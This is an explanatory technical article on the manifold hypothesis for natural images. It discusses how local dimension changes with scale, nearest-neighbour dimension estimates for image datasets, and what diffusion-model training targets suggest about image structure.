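# The manifold hypothesis for natural images: how local dimension changes with scale, and what this means for generalisation

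## Images as points, and what dimension means at a given scale

The manifold hypothesis is the idea that data with very many coordinates, such as photographs or sound recordings, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For natural images, meaning pictures of real scenes rather than arbitrary arrays of pixels, it implies that far fewer numbers than there are pixels would be enough to tell one picture from another. The idea dates from the early days of machine learning, and researchers have often used it to explain why neural networks can learn to classify and generate images from a feasible amount of data. It is hard to state precisely because recent measurements suggest that the number of dimensions around an image depends on the image and on how closely one looks. Interpreting these measurements requires knowing what "dimension" can mean for a cloud of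 data.

### Pictures as points

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 of them, each giving one pixel's brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour picture has three per pixel. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, the grey picture is a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, much as two numbers mark a point on a map. The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, D. The distance between two pictures is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixels. The all-black and all-white pictures are √4,096 = 64 apart, the largest distance possible between two grey pictures of this size.

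Almost all possible images look like static. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that if you drew every pixel at random, over and over, you would practically never get a picture that a person would accept as a natural image. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated how rare such images are by training a neural network to assign a probability to every picture. There are about 10^9860 possible grey pictures at 64 by 64 with 256 brightness levels per pixel, and they estimate that about 10^5180 of these are images of the kind in ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs. A set this rare need not have low dimension. If each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, a solid cube measuring 0.072 on each side takes up roughly the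 same share of the space, and it has all 4,096 dimensions.

Melas-Kyriazi (2020), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning*, points out that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images looks like a double exposure, not a natural image. The set of natural images must therefore be curved.

Some pictures are also far more likely to turn up than others, and a probability distribution describes how likely they are. It can be thought of as one gram of dust scattered through the 4,096-dimensional space, where the share of the dust inside a region is the probability that a picture taken at random lands there. If the dust fills the space, it has a density at each point, and adding up the density over a region gives the region's probability. This doesn't work if all the dust sits on a curve drawn in a plane, because the curve has no area and any ordinary density adds up to zero over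 it. The dust has to be measured per unit of length along the curve instead. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trace several failures of older image generators to their use of a density that fills the space, which the data may not have.

### Manifolds, tangent spaces and reach

A manifold of dimension d is a shape that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. The flat space that best matches the shape near a point is the tangent space at that point. Directions in the tangent space, called tangent directions, run along the surface, and the remaining D − d directions, called normal directions, lead off it. On the surface of the Earth, north and east are tangent directions and up is normal. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which an infinitesimal step stays on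 the surface (Tempczyk, 2025, *Estimating local intrinsic dimension via density estimation*).

For some artificial images, we know d from how the images were made. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, a set of computer-drawn images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. Size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position completely determine the image of a heart, so the heart images form a four-dimensional manifold in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Its tangent directions at a given heart are a slight shift sideways, a slight shift up, a slight turn and a slight enlargement. The squares and the ellipses each form another four-dimensional manifold. Nobody has a list of factors like this for photographs, so their dimension has to be measured.

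Being a manifold is a strict condition, and it is separate from having few dimensions. For this reason, Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, think the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. Three lines that meet in a Y form a one-dimensional shape that is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the junction looks like a straight line. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is hardly low-dimensional. Jones and Lanners think most real data have branches and places where the dimension changes, so low dimension is the reasonable part of the hypothesis and "manifold" the doubtful part. Evidence against a single manifold therefore need not be evidence against low-dimensional structure.

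The theory also constantly uses the reach of a surface, which is the largest distance within which every point has a unique closest point on the surface. A straight line has infinite reach. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A sharp corner has reach zero, because points on the midline inside a V have two closest points, one on each arm, however near the tip they are. For a smooth closed surface, Koulakis and Seibold show that the reach is the smallest value of |p − q|²/(2d) over all pairs of points p and q on the surface, where d is the distance from q to the tangent space at p. On a circle, one end of a chord of length c lies c²/(2R) from the tangent line at the other end, so every pair gives R.

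Reach can be small because the surface bends sharply, or because two stretches that are far apart along the surface pass close to each other in space. For example, two parallel sheets 0.01 apart have a reach of 0.005. Theorems about recovering a surface from samples usually assume some minimum reach, but the reach for photographs is unknown.

### The strict hypothesis and the loose one

In its strict form, the hypothesis is that all of the probability lies exactly on a smooth surface of one fixed dimension d, with d far below D. Mathematical versions typically add conditions that make proofs possible. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026), for example, also requires that the surface be bounded and have no edges, and that the density along it stay above zero everywhere.

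Most people have the loose form in mind. Tempczyk opens with a well-known version by Fefferman and colleagues, in which the data usually fall "in the vicinity of" a low-dimensional manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list ways to relax the strict form in this direction. The dimension can vary from place to place, the surface can have corners and crossings, or most of the mass can lie near the surface instead of all of it lying on the surface. They still defend the strict form as a first approximation, useful even to someone who believes it is slightly wrong.

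The loose form of the hypothesis is broad. The discussion of it in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) includes principal component analysis, which fits a flat subspace to data, and sparsity, the assumption that only a few coordinates are nonzero at a time. The loose form does exclude data whose coordinates vary independently, because then no coordinate helps to predict any other. In photographs, neighbouring pixels do help to predict each other.

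A useful statement of the manifold hypothesis has to give a distance as well as a dimension. The loose form says that images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, which rules out almost nothing unless "near" is given a distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every 64 by 64 greyscale picture lies within 32 of the uniform mid-grey one, and a single point has dimension zero. The strict form says that images lie exactly on the manifold, so it needs no distance, but it is literally false for stored pictures. With 256 brightness levels there are finitely many possible pictures, and a finite set of points has dimension zero however varied the pictures are.

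### Dimension at a given radius

There is a standard way to do this. Pick an image x, draw a ball of radius r around it, and let M(r) be the share of the distribution's mass inside. If the data near x fill a flat d-dimensional sheet evenly, then M(r) = ρr^d for some constant ρ, so doubling the radius multiplies the mass by 2^d. Taking logarithms gives

log M(r) = log ρ + d · log r,

which is a straight line with slope d. The local dimension at radius r is this slope, measured at r. The constant ρ drops out, so the slope does not depend on how much mass there is, only on how fast the mass grows. In practice one compares two radii: the base-2 logarithm of M(2r)/M(r) is the average local dimension between r and 2r.

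Mathematicians usually let r shrink to zero, which gives the pointwise dimension, a single number for each point that doesn't depend on a radius. *The Geometry of Chaotic Dynamics* (2011) gives this definition with the caveats that the limit may not exist and that limited data rarely come close to it. With a finite sample, a small enough ball around x contains only x, so the slope is zero. People who work with data therefore fit a slope over a range of radii and hope that it approximates the limit. *Scale-local dimensions of strange attractors* instead takes the slope at each scale as the basic quantity and obtains the limit as an average of those slopes over ever smaller scales.

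The limit leaves out how mass grows with r at larger scales. For example, suppose a total mass of 1 is spread evenly over a strip of length 1 and thickness 0.01, and a disc of radius r sits at its centre. While r is below 0.005, the disc fits inside the strip and holds a mass of πr²/0.01. When r is well above 0.005 but below 0.5, the disc covers a stretch of strip about 2r long and holds a mass of about 2r. Once r passes 0.5, the disc holds essentially all the mass, and increasing r adds essentially nothing.

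| Radius r | Mass within r | Mass within 2r | Local dimension between r and 2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00031 | 0.00126 | 2.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.0079 | 0.0191 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.0998 | 0.1999 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The strip looks like a surface up close, a line at middle distances, and a point from far away. Its pointwise dimension is 2, but that doesn't help anyone whose measurements are no finer than 0.05. The slope falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the distance grows, which is why the second row shows 1.28. Greif (2026), in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, describes the same progression for noisy data scattered around a curve in three dimensions, where zooming in reveals the noise, so the curve looks like a surface and then a solid. Greif also finds it in simulated jets, the sprays of particles from proton collisions, whose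 apparent dimension mostly falls as the distance grows.

Local dimension can also fall as one zooms in. A thread wound into a flat spiral of radius 1, with 0.01 between neighbouring turns, is about 314 long and is a one-dimensional curve at every point. Tempczyk uses a spiral of this kind as a textbook one-dimensional manifold. Around a point on the thread halfway out from the middle, a disc of radius 0.001 contains a single short piece of thread, and doubling the radius doubles the mass inside, so the local dimension is 1. A disc of radius 0.1 contains pieces of about twenty turns, which together hold about 1% of the mass. Doubling the radius to 0.2 quadruples this to about 4%, so the local dimension is 2. Guth and colleagues draw a pair of similar examples, one whose dimension falls from 2 to 0 as the neighbourhood grows and one whose dimension rises from 0 to 2, to argue that any measure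 of dimension must depend on both location and scale.

A sample from the spiral can also be misleading. With 1,000 points, the average gap between neighbouring points along the thread is 0.31, thirty times the distance between turns, so nearly all the closest neighbours of any point sit on other turns. The estimated dimension will be close to 2, and it takes more than 30,000 points before the estimate starts to fall towards 1. The spiral's reach is at most 0.005, half the gap between turns, and its true dimension appears only at distances of about that size or below. The strip is convex, so its reach is infinite, but its dimension still changes with distance because it is thin. A change of dimension with distance can therefore come from folding or from thickness, and we can't always tell which from the slope alone.

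### Three things called scale

Image researchers use "scale" for at least three quantities. Here it means the size of the neighbourhood around an image in pixel space, written as r in the last few paragraphs.

Scale here means a radius, not resolution, which is the number of pixels in a picture. But sampling the same scenes at 128 by 128 instead of 64 by 64 raises D from 4,096 to 16,384 and roughly doubles the distance between any two pictures, because there are four times as many squared differences to add. A radius measured at one resolution therefore needs a correction before it applies at another.

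Scale also does not mean the size of a patch within the picture. The best-known early result on the geometry of images is about patches. According to *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, Carlsson and colleagues found in 2008 that patches of 3 by 3 pixels from natural images concentrate around a two-dimensional manifold in the nine-dimensional space of pixel values. This is good evidence of structure in small patches, but it does not settle the dimension of whole pictures, which combine many patches in many ways.

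The distance between two images in pixel space does not determine how large an area of the picture differs. A step of length 1 in the 4,096-dimensional space can turn one pixel from black to white, or change every pixel by 1/64, about four of the 256 brightness levels. A viewer would spot the first change but might miss the second. Distance and area are loosely connected, however, in networks trained to remove noise. In *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019), as in earlier work on denoising networks, the learned patterns tended to cover more of the picture as the noise grew.

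### Noise as a measure of scale

Counting mass in balls does not work for whole photographs, because even a large collection has almost nothing within a small radius of any given picture. Most recent work therefore probes neighbourhoods by adding noise to a clean image x. Each pixel gets an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This moves the image a distance of about σ√D, with very little variation when D is large. At 4,096 pixels, noise of 0.01 per pixel moves it by about 0.64. Noise level and ball radius both measure scale, but σ must be multiplied by √D before the two can be compared.

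A denoiser estimates the clean picture from a noisy one. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error returns the average of all clean pictures that could have led to the noisy one, each weighted by its probability given the noisy picture. Networks learn to approximate this denoiser from training pairs made by adding noise to photographs. A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, from imperceptible to overwhelming, and used to generate images. It starts from pure noise, removes a little, and repeats at lower and lower noise levels until a picture remains. Some authors describe the same models in terms of the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy picture rises fastest. The two descriptions are equivalent because the score equals the denoiser's correction divided by the noise variance.

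Under the strict hypothesis, *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* shows that at low noise the optimal denoiser sends a noisy picture to the closest point on the surface, up to an error that vanishes with the noise. Reach matters here because the closest point has to be unique. The denoiser thus removes the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface and leaves the part along it, because a picture shifted along the surface is another plausible picture. The remaining error measures the number of tangent directions, which is the idea behind effective dimensionality.

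The dimension at a given scale can also be estimated from probability densities. *LIDL* (2022), a method that Tempczyk develops further in the thesis, does this by adding noise of size σ and measuring how the density changes. Noise along a d-dimensional sheet swaps probability between neighbouring parts of the sheet and changes the density little. Noise across the sheet spreads probability into D − d empty directions, and each of these divides the density by a factor proportional to σ. The logarithm of the density at a point on the sheet therefore changes linearly with log σ, with slope d − D, so fitting the slope gives d. On the strip, where D is 2, noise of 0.0001 leaves the density at the centre unchanged, so the slope is 0 and d = 2. Noise of 0.1 gives a slope close to −1 and d = 1, and noise of 100 gives −2 and d = 0. The discs gave the same three dimensions.

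### What it means to generalise

A classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "bicycle", and it generalises if it makes few errors on pictures it did not train on. Melas-Kyriazi compares a model that fails at this to a student who memorises the answers to an old exam and cannot handle a new question. Researchers want to know the expected loss, which is the average penalty for the model's errors over the whole distribution of pictures. They cannot compute it, so they estimate it on held-out pictures with known labels.

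A generative model has no labels to check its output against. A generator that stored its training photographs and returned one at random would produce flawless pictures without having learned anything beyond them. Researchers call this memorisation. To test whether a model does more than memorise, Guth and colleagues use a procedure that Kadkhodaie and colleagues introduced in 2024. They split a collection into two halves with no picture in common, train one model on each half, and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the same pictures. The models disagreed widely when trained on 10 pictures each, but gave nearly identical values when trained on 100,000 each. This agreement, called strong generalisation, shows that the result no longer depends on which photographs the model saw. As Guth and colleagues acknowledge, the result could still be wrong, because two networks of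 the same design could share the same bias.

The curse of dimensionality is that the data needed to learn a general function or density grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten samples cover a line well enough, a square needs a hundred, and the space of 64 by 64 grey images needs 10^4096. A dataset of 100,000 photographs is tiny by comparison. If images lie near a set of much lower dimension d, the exponent might be d instead of the worst-case D, the number of pixels.

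## The case for a single low-dimensional manifold

The strongest version of the manifold hypothesis is that photographs lie near a single surface whose dimension is a few dozen everywhere. Many image researchers have reasons for working as if this were true.

### Two intuitive arguments

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, credit two arguments for the manifold hypothesis to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The first is that natural images are extremely rare among random arrays of pixels. The second is that you can change any natural image smoothly into others. For example, raising the contrast a little or moving the camera produces another natural image close to the original.

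Rarity alone does not limit the dimension, because a small solid cube can fill just as little of pixel space and still have full dimension. Smooth changes to a scene give only a minimum. Suppose you photograph a mug on a table. You can move the camera in three directions, turn it in three ways, move the lamp in three directions and dim it, and each small change gives another plausible photograph. If these changes affect the picture independently, at least ten directions in pixel space stay on the surface, so d is at least ten there. The argument gives no upper limit, and would also allow a d of ten thousand.

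We can find an upper limit on the dimension of a set of photographs by considering how a camera turns scenes into pictures. Suppose that m numbers describe the scene, and that any change in those numbers changes the picture by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The map from scenes to pictures then cannot raise dimension, so the pictures form a set of at most m dimensions, however many pixels the camera has. I think this is the strongest form of the intuition, because it turns a claim about pixels into a claim about how many numbers are needed to describe a scene.

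A few dozen parameters might be enough to describe a picture of a mug. A picture of a gravel path needs thousands, because every stone has its own position and tilt. The argument for a low-dimensional manifold is therefore much more convincing for pictures of a few smooth objects than for pictures full of texture.

### The shape of 3 by 3 patches

The distribution of very small image patches can be mapped directly, because a few million samples are enough to cover a space of seven or eight dimensions. In 2003 Lee, Pedersen and Mumford cut 3 by 3 patches out of a large collection of photographs and took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness. They kept the 20% of patches with the most contrast, subtracted each patch's average and rescaled all the patches to the same contrast, which makes each patch a point on a seven-dimensional sphere. The patches crowded around a two-dimensional surface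 made of slightly blurred straight edges, whereas patches without any structure would cover the sphere evenly. The surface's two coordinates are the edge's angle and its distance from the patch's centre.

The best-known result is from 2008. Carlsson and colleagues took patches prepared in much the same way, kept those in the densest parts of the sphere, and used software to count the connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids that these points form. The very densest patches form a circle, made up of smooth gradients from dark to light in every direction. A fuller model is a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside.

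The Klein bottle follows from a simple description of a patch. Let s be the position along a direction θ, so that s = x cos θ + y sin θ, and let the brightness be

sin φ · s + cos φ · s²,

up to an added constant and some rescaling. If φ is 90°, the patch is a gradient from dark to light. If φ is 0° or 180°, it is a stripe along the middle, dark in one case and bright in the other. Two angles, θ and φ, describe every patch of this type, and two independent angles normally make a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. But turning θ by 180° changes the sign of s, and changing the sign of φ as well restores the original brightness. The pair (θ + 180°, −φ) is therefore the same patch as (θ, φ). Gluing the torus to itself in this reversed way produces a Klein bottle.

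This is unusually good evidence, because the researchers identified the surface itself and not only its dimension. But it covers only high-contrast patches, with average brightness and contrast removed. Restoring these two values gives about four numbers per patch instead of nine. A 64 by 64 grey picture fits 441 such patches side by side, so it would have about 1,764 dimensions if they all varied independently, and far fewer if each patch largely determined its neighbours.

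Neighbouring patches constrain each other, since an edge that leaves one usually enters the next, but distant patches constrain each other much less. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* plots pairs of pixels from 100 small photographs. The values of adjacent pixels lie close to a diagonal line, while those of two distant pixels scatter widely. When regions vary independently, their dimensions add, so a two-dimensional surface for patches is compatible with a whole-picture dimension of thirty or of several hundred.

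### Inferring dimension from nearest neighbours

For whole photographs, researchers have to infer the dimension from the distances between images. Levina and Bickel published the standard nearest-neighbour estimator in 2005.

Let T₁, T₂, …, T_k be the distances from an image x to its k nearest neighbours in a dataset, in increasing order. If the mass within a radius r of x grows as ρr^d, at least out to T_k, then a neighbour within T_k lies within a smaller radius r with probability (r/T_k)^d. Let s_j = ln(T_k/T_j) for each of the k − 1 closer neighbours. A randomly chosen one of these logarithms exceeds u if its neighbour lies within T_k·e^(−u), which has probability e^(−du). The logarithms therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/d.

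In high dimension, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so a point's neighbours are at nearly the same distance from it. The ratios of those distances are therefore close to 1, and their logarithms are close to 0.

To estimate d, choose the value that makes the observed logarithms most probable. Their joint probability density is d^(k−1) · e^(−d·Σs_j). The logarithm of this is (k − 1) log d − d·Σs_j, and setting its derivative to zero gives

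d̂(x) = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k/T_j), with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1.

Levina and Bickel reached the same formula by treating the number of neighbours within a growing radius as a random counting process.

Suppose an image has its five nearest neighbours at distances 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The logarithms of 10/6, 10/7, 10/8 and 10/9 are 0.511, 0.357, 0.223 and 0.105, which add up to 1.196, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.196, or about 3.3. A second image has neighbours at 9.0, 9.4, 9.6, 9.8 and 10. The logarithms are 0.105, 0.062, 0.041 and 0.020, which add up to 0.228, so the estimate is about 17.5.

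Levina and Bickel averaged such estimates over all the images, which would give 10.4 here. MacKay and Ghahramani, also in 2005, suggested averaging the inverses and then inverting the result. In the example, this means dividing the number of logarithms, 8, by their sum, 1.424, which gives 5.6. They suggested this because, under the assumptions above, the inverse of a single estimate is right on average, while the estimate itself is too high on average by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). This factor is 2 when k = 3.

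The correction is right if every image has the same local dimension, because all the logarithms are then draws from one distribution. But the method gives a single number for a dataset even when local dimension varies between images. If the two images in the example really lay on pieces of dimension 3 and 18, the estimate of 5.6 would describe neither.

### The estimates for photographs

Pope and colleagues applied the corrected formula to seven standard image collections. The table shows five: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in 100 and 10 categories) and ImageNet.

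| Dataset | Pixel values per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Even the highest ImageNet estimate is one dimension per 3,500 pixel values. The datasets also rank as most people would guess, with digits simplest and varied photographs most complex. This order is nearly the same across values of k. Pope and colleagues say it does not depend on k, but CelebA, a collection of faces, has a lower estimate than CIFAR-100 at k = 3 (9 against 11) and a higher one at k = 10 (24 against 22). They also found that classifiers tend to need more training pictures when the estimated dimension is higher.

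Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of photographs, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial pictures. They used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Its layers are linear maps, shifts and a function that replaces negative values with zero, none of which can raise dimension. Setting 118 of the 128 numbers to zero and varying the other 10 therefore produces pictures with intrinsic dimension at most 10, even though each has 49,152 pixel values. For pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, the estimates converged to around 10. For some other categories, such as coffee, they settled lower, possibly because those pictures vary in fewer than ten ways.

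The check is good evidence that the method can find a dimension of about 10 in realistic pictures, but weaker evidence that it can find one of 43 or more. With 10,000 basenji pictures and k = 20, the estimate was 27.9 for 32 free entries, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. Either the generator makes little use of the extra entries or the method stops detecting them.

Pope and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images along 2,560 independent directions, which gives the data a dimension of at least 2,560. Their estimates ranged from 136 to 197, and they attributed the shortfall to too few samples. The method therefore underestimates high dimensions, an error that favours the hypothesis, and the estimate of 43 for ImageNet is probably better read as a lower limit than as a measurement.

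### A formal test

Mathematicians have also put the hypothesis into a form that data could refute. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2016), Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan assume that the data are independent draws from some distribution inside a ball of radius 1. The user chooses a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and a tolerance ε for the average squared distance between the data and the surface. The algorithm then returns one of two answers, and they prove that it is correct with a probability that the user can set as high as desired:

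- A d-dimensional surface with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C fits the data to within Cε.
- No d-dimensional surface with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ fits the data to within ε/C.

Here C is a constant greater than 1, so for some distributions both answers are true. The limits on volume and reach are essential because, without them, a thin enough surface could wind close to every data point, like the thread in the spiral, and every dataset would pass the test.

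The number of samples the test needs does not depend on the number of pixels, but it grows at least in proportion to V/τ^d, where V is the manifold's volume, τ its reach and d its dimension. For d = 26, the lowest estimate for ImageNet, a reach of 0.1 and the volume of a flat 26-dimensional disc of radius 1 make V/τ^d about 5 × 10²², while ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million pictures. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of samples. Nobody knows what volume or reach to use for photographs, so the theorem shows that the hypothesis is testable in principle but leaves the case of photographs open.

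### Should a network predict the picture or the noise?

Since late 2025, the engineering of image generators has provided a new kind of support for the single-manifold view. To train a diffusion model, one mixes a clean picture x with random noise ε to get z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all picture). Given z and t, the network can estimate the clean picture, the noise, or the velocity, x − ε. Simple arithmetic converts any of these into the other two, so the choice would not matter for a network of unlimited capacity. Most diffusion models have predicted noise or velocity.

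Li and He (2025) argue in *Back to Basics* that the manifold hypothesis makes the choice between predicting the clean image and predicting the noise matter for real networks. Clean images lie near a low-dimensional surface, so a network of limited width can discard most of its input and still produce one. Noise varies in every direction, so a network that predicts it has to preserve all of it from input to output.

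They first tested this on two-dimensional data placed in spaces of 2, 8, 16 and 512 dimensions, using a network with 256 units per layer. Clean-data prediction worked in all four spaces, while noise and velocity prediction did poorly at 16 dimensions and failed at 512.

They then trained transformers on ImageNet. A transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes each one as a unit. A 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 pixel values, the same as the network's width, while a 4 by 4 patch has 48. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a model that generates a picture in one step instead of many. Such a model is usually trained to predict the average velocity between two points on the path from noise to picture. The scores in the table are Fréchet Inception distances (FID), which compare the statistics of generated and real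 pictures. Lower scores are better, and scores in the hundreds mean that generation has failed.

| Experiment | Patch | Clean image | Noise | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and He | 16 by 16 | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |
| Li and He | 4 by 4 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| *Pixel Mean Flows* | 16 by 16 | 9.56 | not tested | 164.89 |
| *Pixel Mean Flows* | 4 by 4 | 3.80 | not tested | 3.82 |

The pattern is what Li and He's argument predicts. In *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) designed a network around the same idea, and it reached an FID of 1.48 on ImageNet at 256 by 256. They call the low dimension of image patches an "empirical and conjectural premise", citing Li and He's success as well as nearest-neighbour estimates, including those of Pope and colleagues.

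### What else could explain the failures

The failure of noise prediction is weak evidence about images. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, consider a network whose first layer keeps only r of the D input directions. Later layers cannot recover the noise in the other D − r directions. When the predicted noise is converted into a clean picture, the squared error is therefore at least σ²(D − r), where σ is the noise level relative to the picture. The proof requires only that the data have finite variance, so the same lower bound would apply to pictures of pure static.

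Their measurements match the theory closely. With a first layer that keeps 128 of each patch's 768 directions, the floor on the noise predictor's error at σ = 19 is 300.833 per pixel value, and the trained predictor's error was 300.836. The clean-image predictor's error was 0.110. They then added the noisy input back to the noise predictor's output in the right proportion, so that the network had to predict only a scaled clean picture. This lowered the FID from 412.11 to 9.15, compared with 9.13 for ordinary clean-image prediction.

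The toy experiment has a separate problem. Martin, Gagneux and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis*, point out that placing the same two-dimensional data in more dimensions leaves its variance unchanged but adds noise in every new direction. Going from 2 to 512 dimensions therefore makes the signal 256 times weaker relative to the noise. When they reduced the noise to compensate, the number of dimensions had little effect on which target worked. When they kept 256 dimensions and varied only the noise, the ranking of the targets could reverse, even though the data surface stayed the same.

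The network's design matters too. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Flow Matching*, compared the two targets on CIFAR-10 using transformers with three patch sizes. Velocity prediction scored better with the smallest patches (12.21 against 19.16) but failed with the largest (322.08 against 79.11). It also scored better on 128 by 128 faces with a U-Net, a network of local filters that works at several resolutions. Each comparison used the same pictures for both targets, so their dimension was the same too. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adds that larger models do best with velocity-like prediction in more directions, which suggests that part of the effect comes from a shortage of capacity. Capacity and training conditions may not explain the whole effect, however. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion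 Models* (2026), both targets trained stably when the network started from the weights of an existing model, and clean-image prediction still scored better.

Gagneux and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension directly. They built 32 by 32 images by adding up m fixed wave patterns with random strengths, so that the intrinsic dimension was exactly m. They tried m = 4, 8 and 16. For a transformer with 16 by 16 patches and for a plain fully connected network, the advantage of clean-image prediction grew as m fell, as Li and He would expect. For the U-Net, the same prediction target was better at every m. Low dimension therefore helps clean-image prediction only in networks that compress their input coarsely.

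The successes of clean-image prediction are more informative than the failures of the alternatives. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows, on synthetic data of known dimension d, that clean-image prediction works once the narrowest layer is at least d wide, whatever the ambient dimension. Narrowing the first layer and checking for a collapse can therefore tell us something about real patches. When Li and He tried this with 16 by 16 patches, widths from 32 to 512 improved the FID by up to about 1.3, and even a width of 16 did not cause a collapse. Networks also seem to learn such a compression without a narrow layer. *What kills v-prediction?* (2026) reports that a clean-image predictor with a full-width first layer still learned to concentrate on the directions in which patches vary most, while a velocity predictor kept a broader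 range.

The width of 16 limits each patch, and a 256 by 256 picture has 256 patches. Apart from the noise level and the category label, the network's estimate of the clean picture therefore depends on 4,096 numbers, so its estimates form a set of at most 4,096 dimensions in a space of 196,608. This upper limit applies to a set of passable pictures and does not depend on nearest neighbours, but it is almost a hundred times higher than Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for ImageNet.

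## The case for several pieces of different dimension

Handwritten 1s differ mainly in length, thickness and slant. An 8 has two loops, each with its own size and shape, so it takes more numbers to describe. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so if 8s can vary in more ways than 1s, the two cannot lie on one manifold.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) start from this example in *The Union of Manifolds Hypothesis and its Implications for Deep Generative Modelling* and propose that image data lie on several separate surfaces, each connected and each with its own dimension. Their proposal is new in letting the dimensions differ, because several disconnected surfaces of the same dimension d still count as one d-dimensional manifold.

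### Whether classes lie on separate surfaces

Brown and colleagues use class labels as a guide to which images lie on the same piece. You can gradually deform any 9 into any other 9 without leaving the 9s, but deforming a 9 into a 3 would probably take you through shapes that are neither digit.

Their test relies on a limitation of one family of image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures in a single pass through a network. The network is a continuous function and the random numbers come from one connected cloud, so the pictures must also form a connected set, as Brown and colleagues prove. If there are gaps between the real classes, a single generator of this kind has to put some of its pictures in the gaps, but separate generators for each class don't have to.

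They therefore trained one generator on each class and compared these with a single generator trained on all the images, using the same total number of training steps. As a control, they trained separate generators on random groups of images. The table gives the FID scores (lower is better) for variational autoencoders, a common generator of this kind.

| Dataset | One generator | One per random group | One per class |
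|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 110.7 | 155.4 | 81.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100.1 | 125.6 | 87.7 |
| SVHN | 93.2 | 115.6 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 213.8 | 232.3 | 202.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 198.4 | 220.9 | 203.3 |

Separate generators have more weights in total than a single one, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because in the control, splitting the data into random groups did worse than not splitting it at all. Splitting by class helped on every dataset except CIFAR-100. Brown and colleagues attribute the exception to CIFAR-100's small classes, which have only 500 training images each.

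The experiment shows that classes are easier to model one at a time. It is weaker evidence for gaps between them, because networks also have trouble reproducing two dense regions joined by a thin bridge. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may overlap.

### Whether the classes differ in dimension

Brown and colleagues then applied the nearest-neighbour estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. To check that this was not just sampling noise, they repeated the estimate on 11 random subsets of each class, mostly of 1,000 images. The estimates varied much less within a class than between classes, again except in SVHN.

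Methods based on diffusion models also find differences in dimension. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, make thousands of slightly noisy copies of an image and use a trained model to find the direction from each copy back towards the data. Close to a surface, these directions are nearly all normal to it, so counting the independent ones gives D − d. On a test set of a 10-dimensional and a 30-dimensional sphere, the method estimated the dimensions as 10 and 31.

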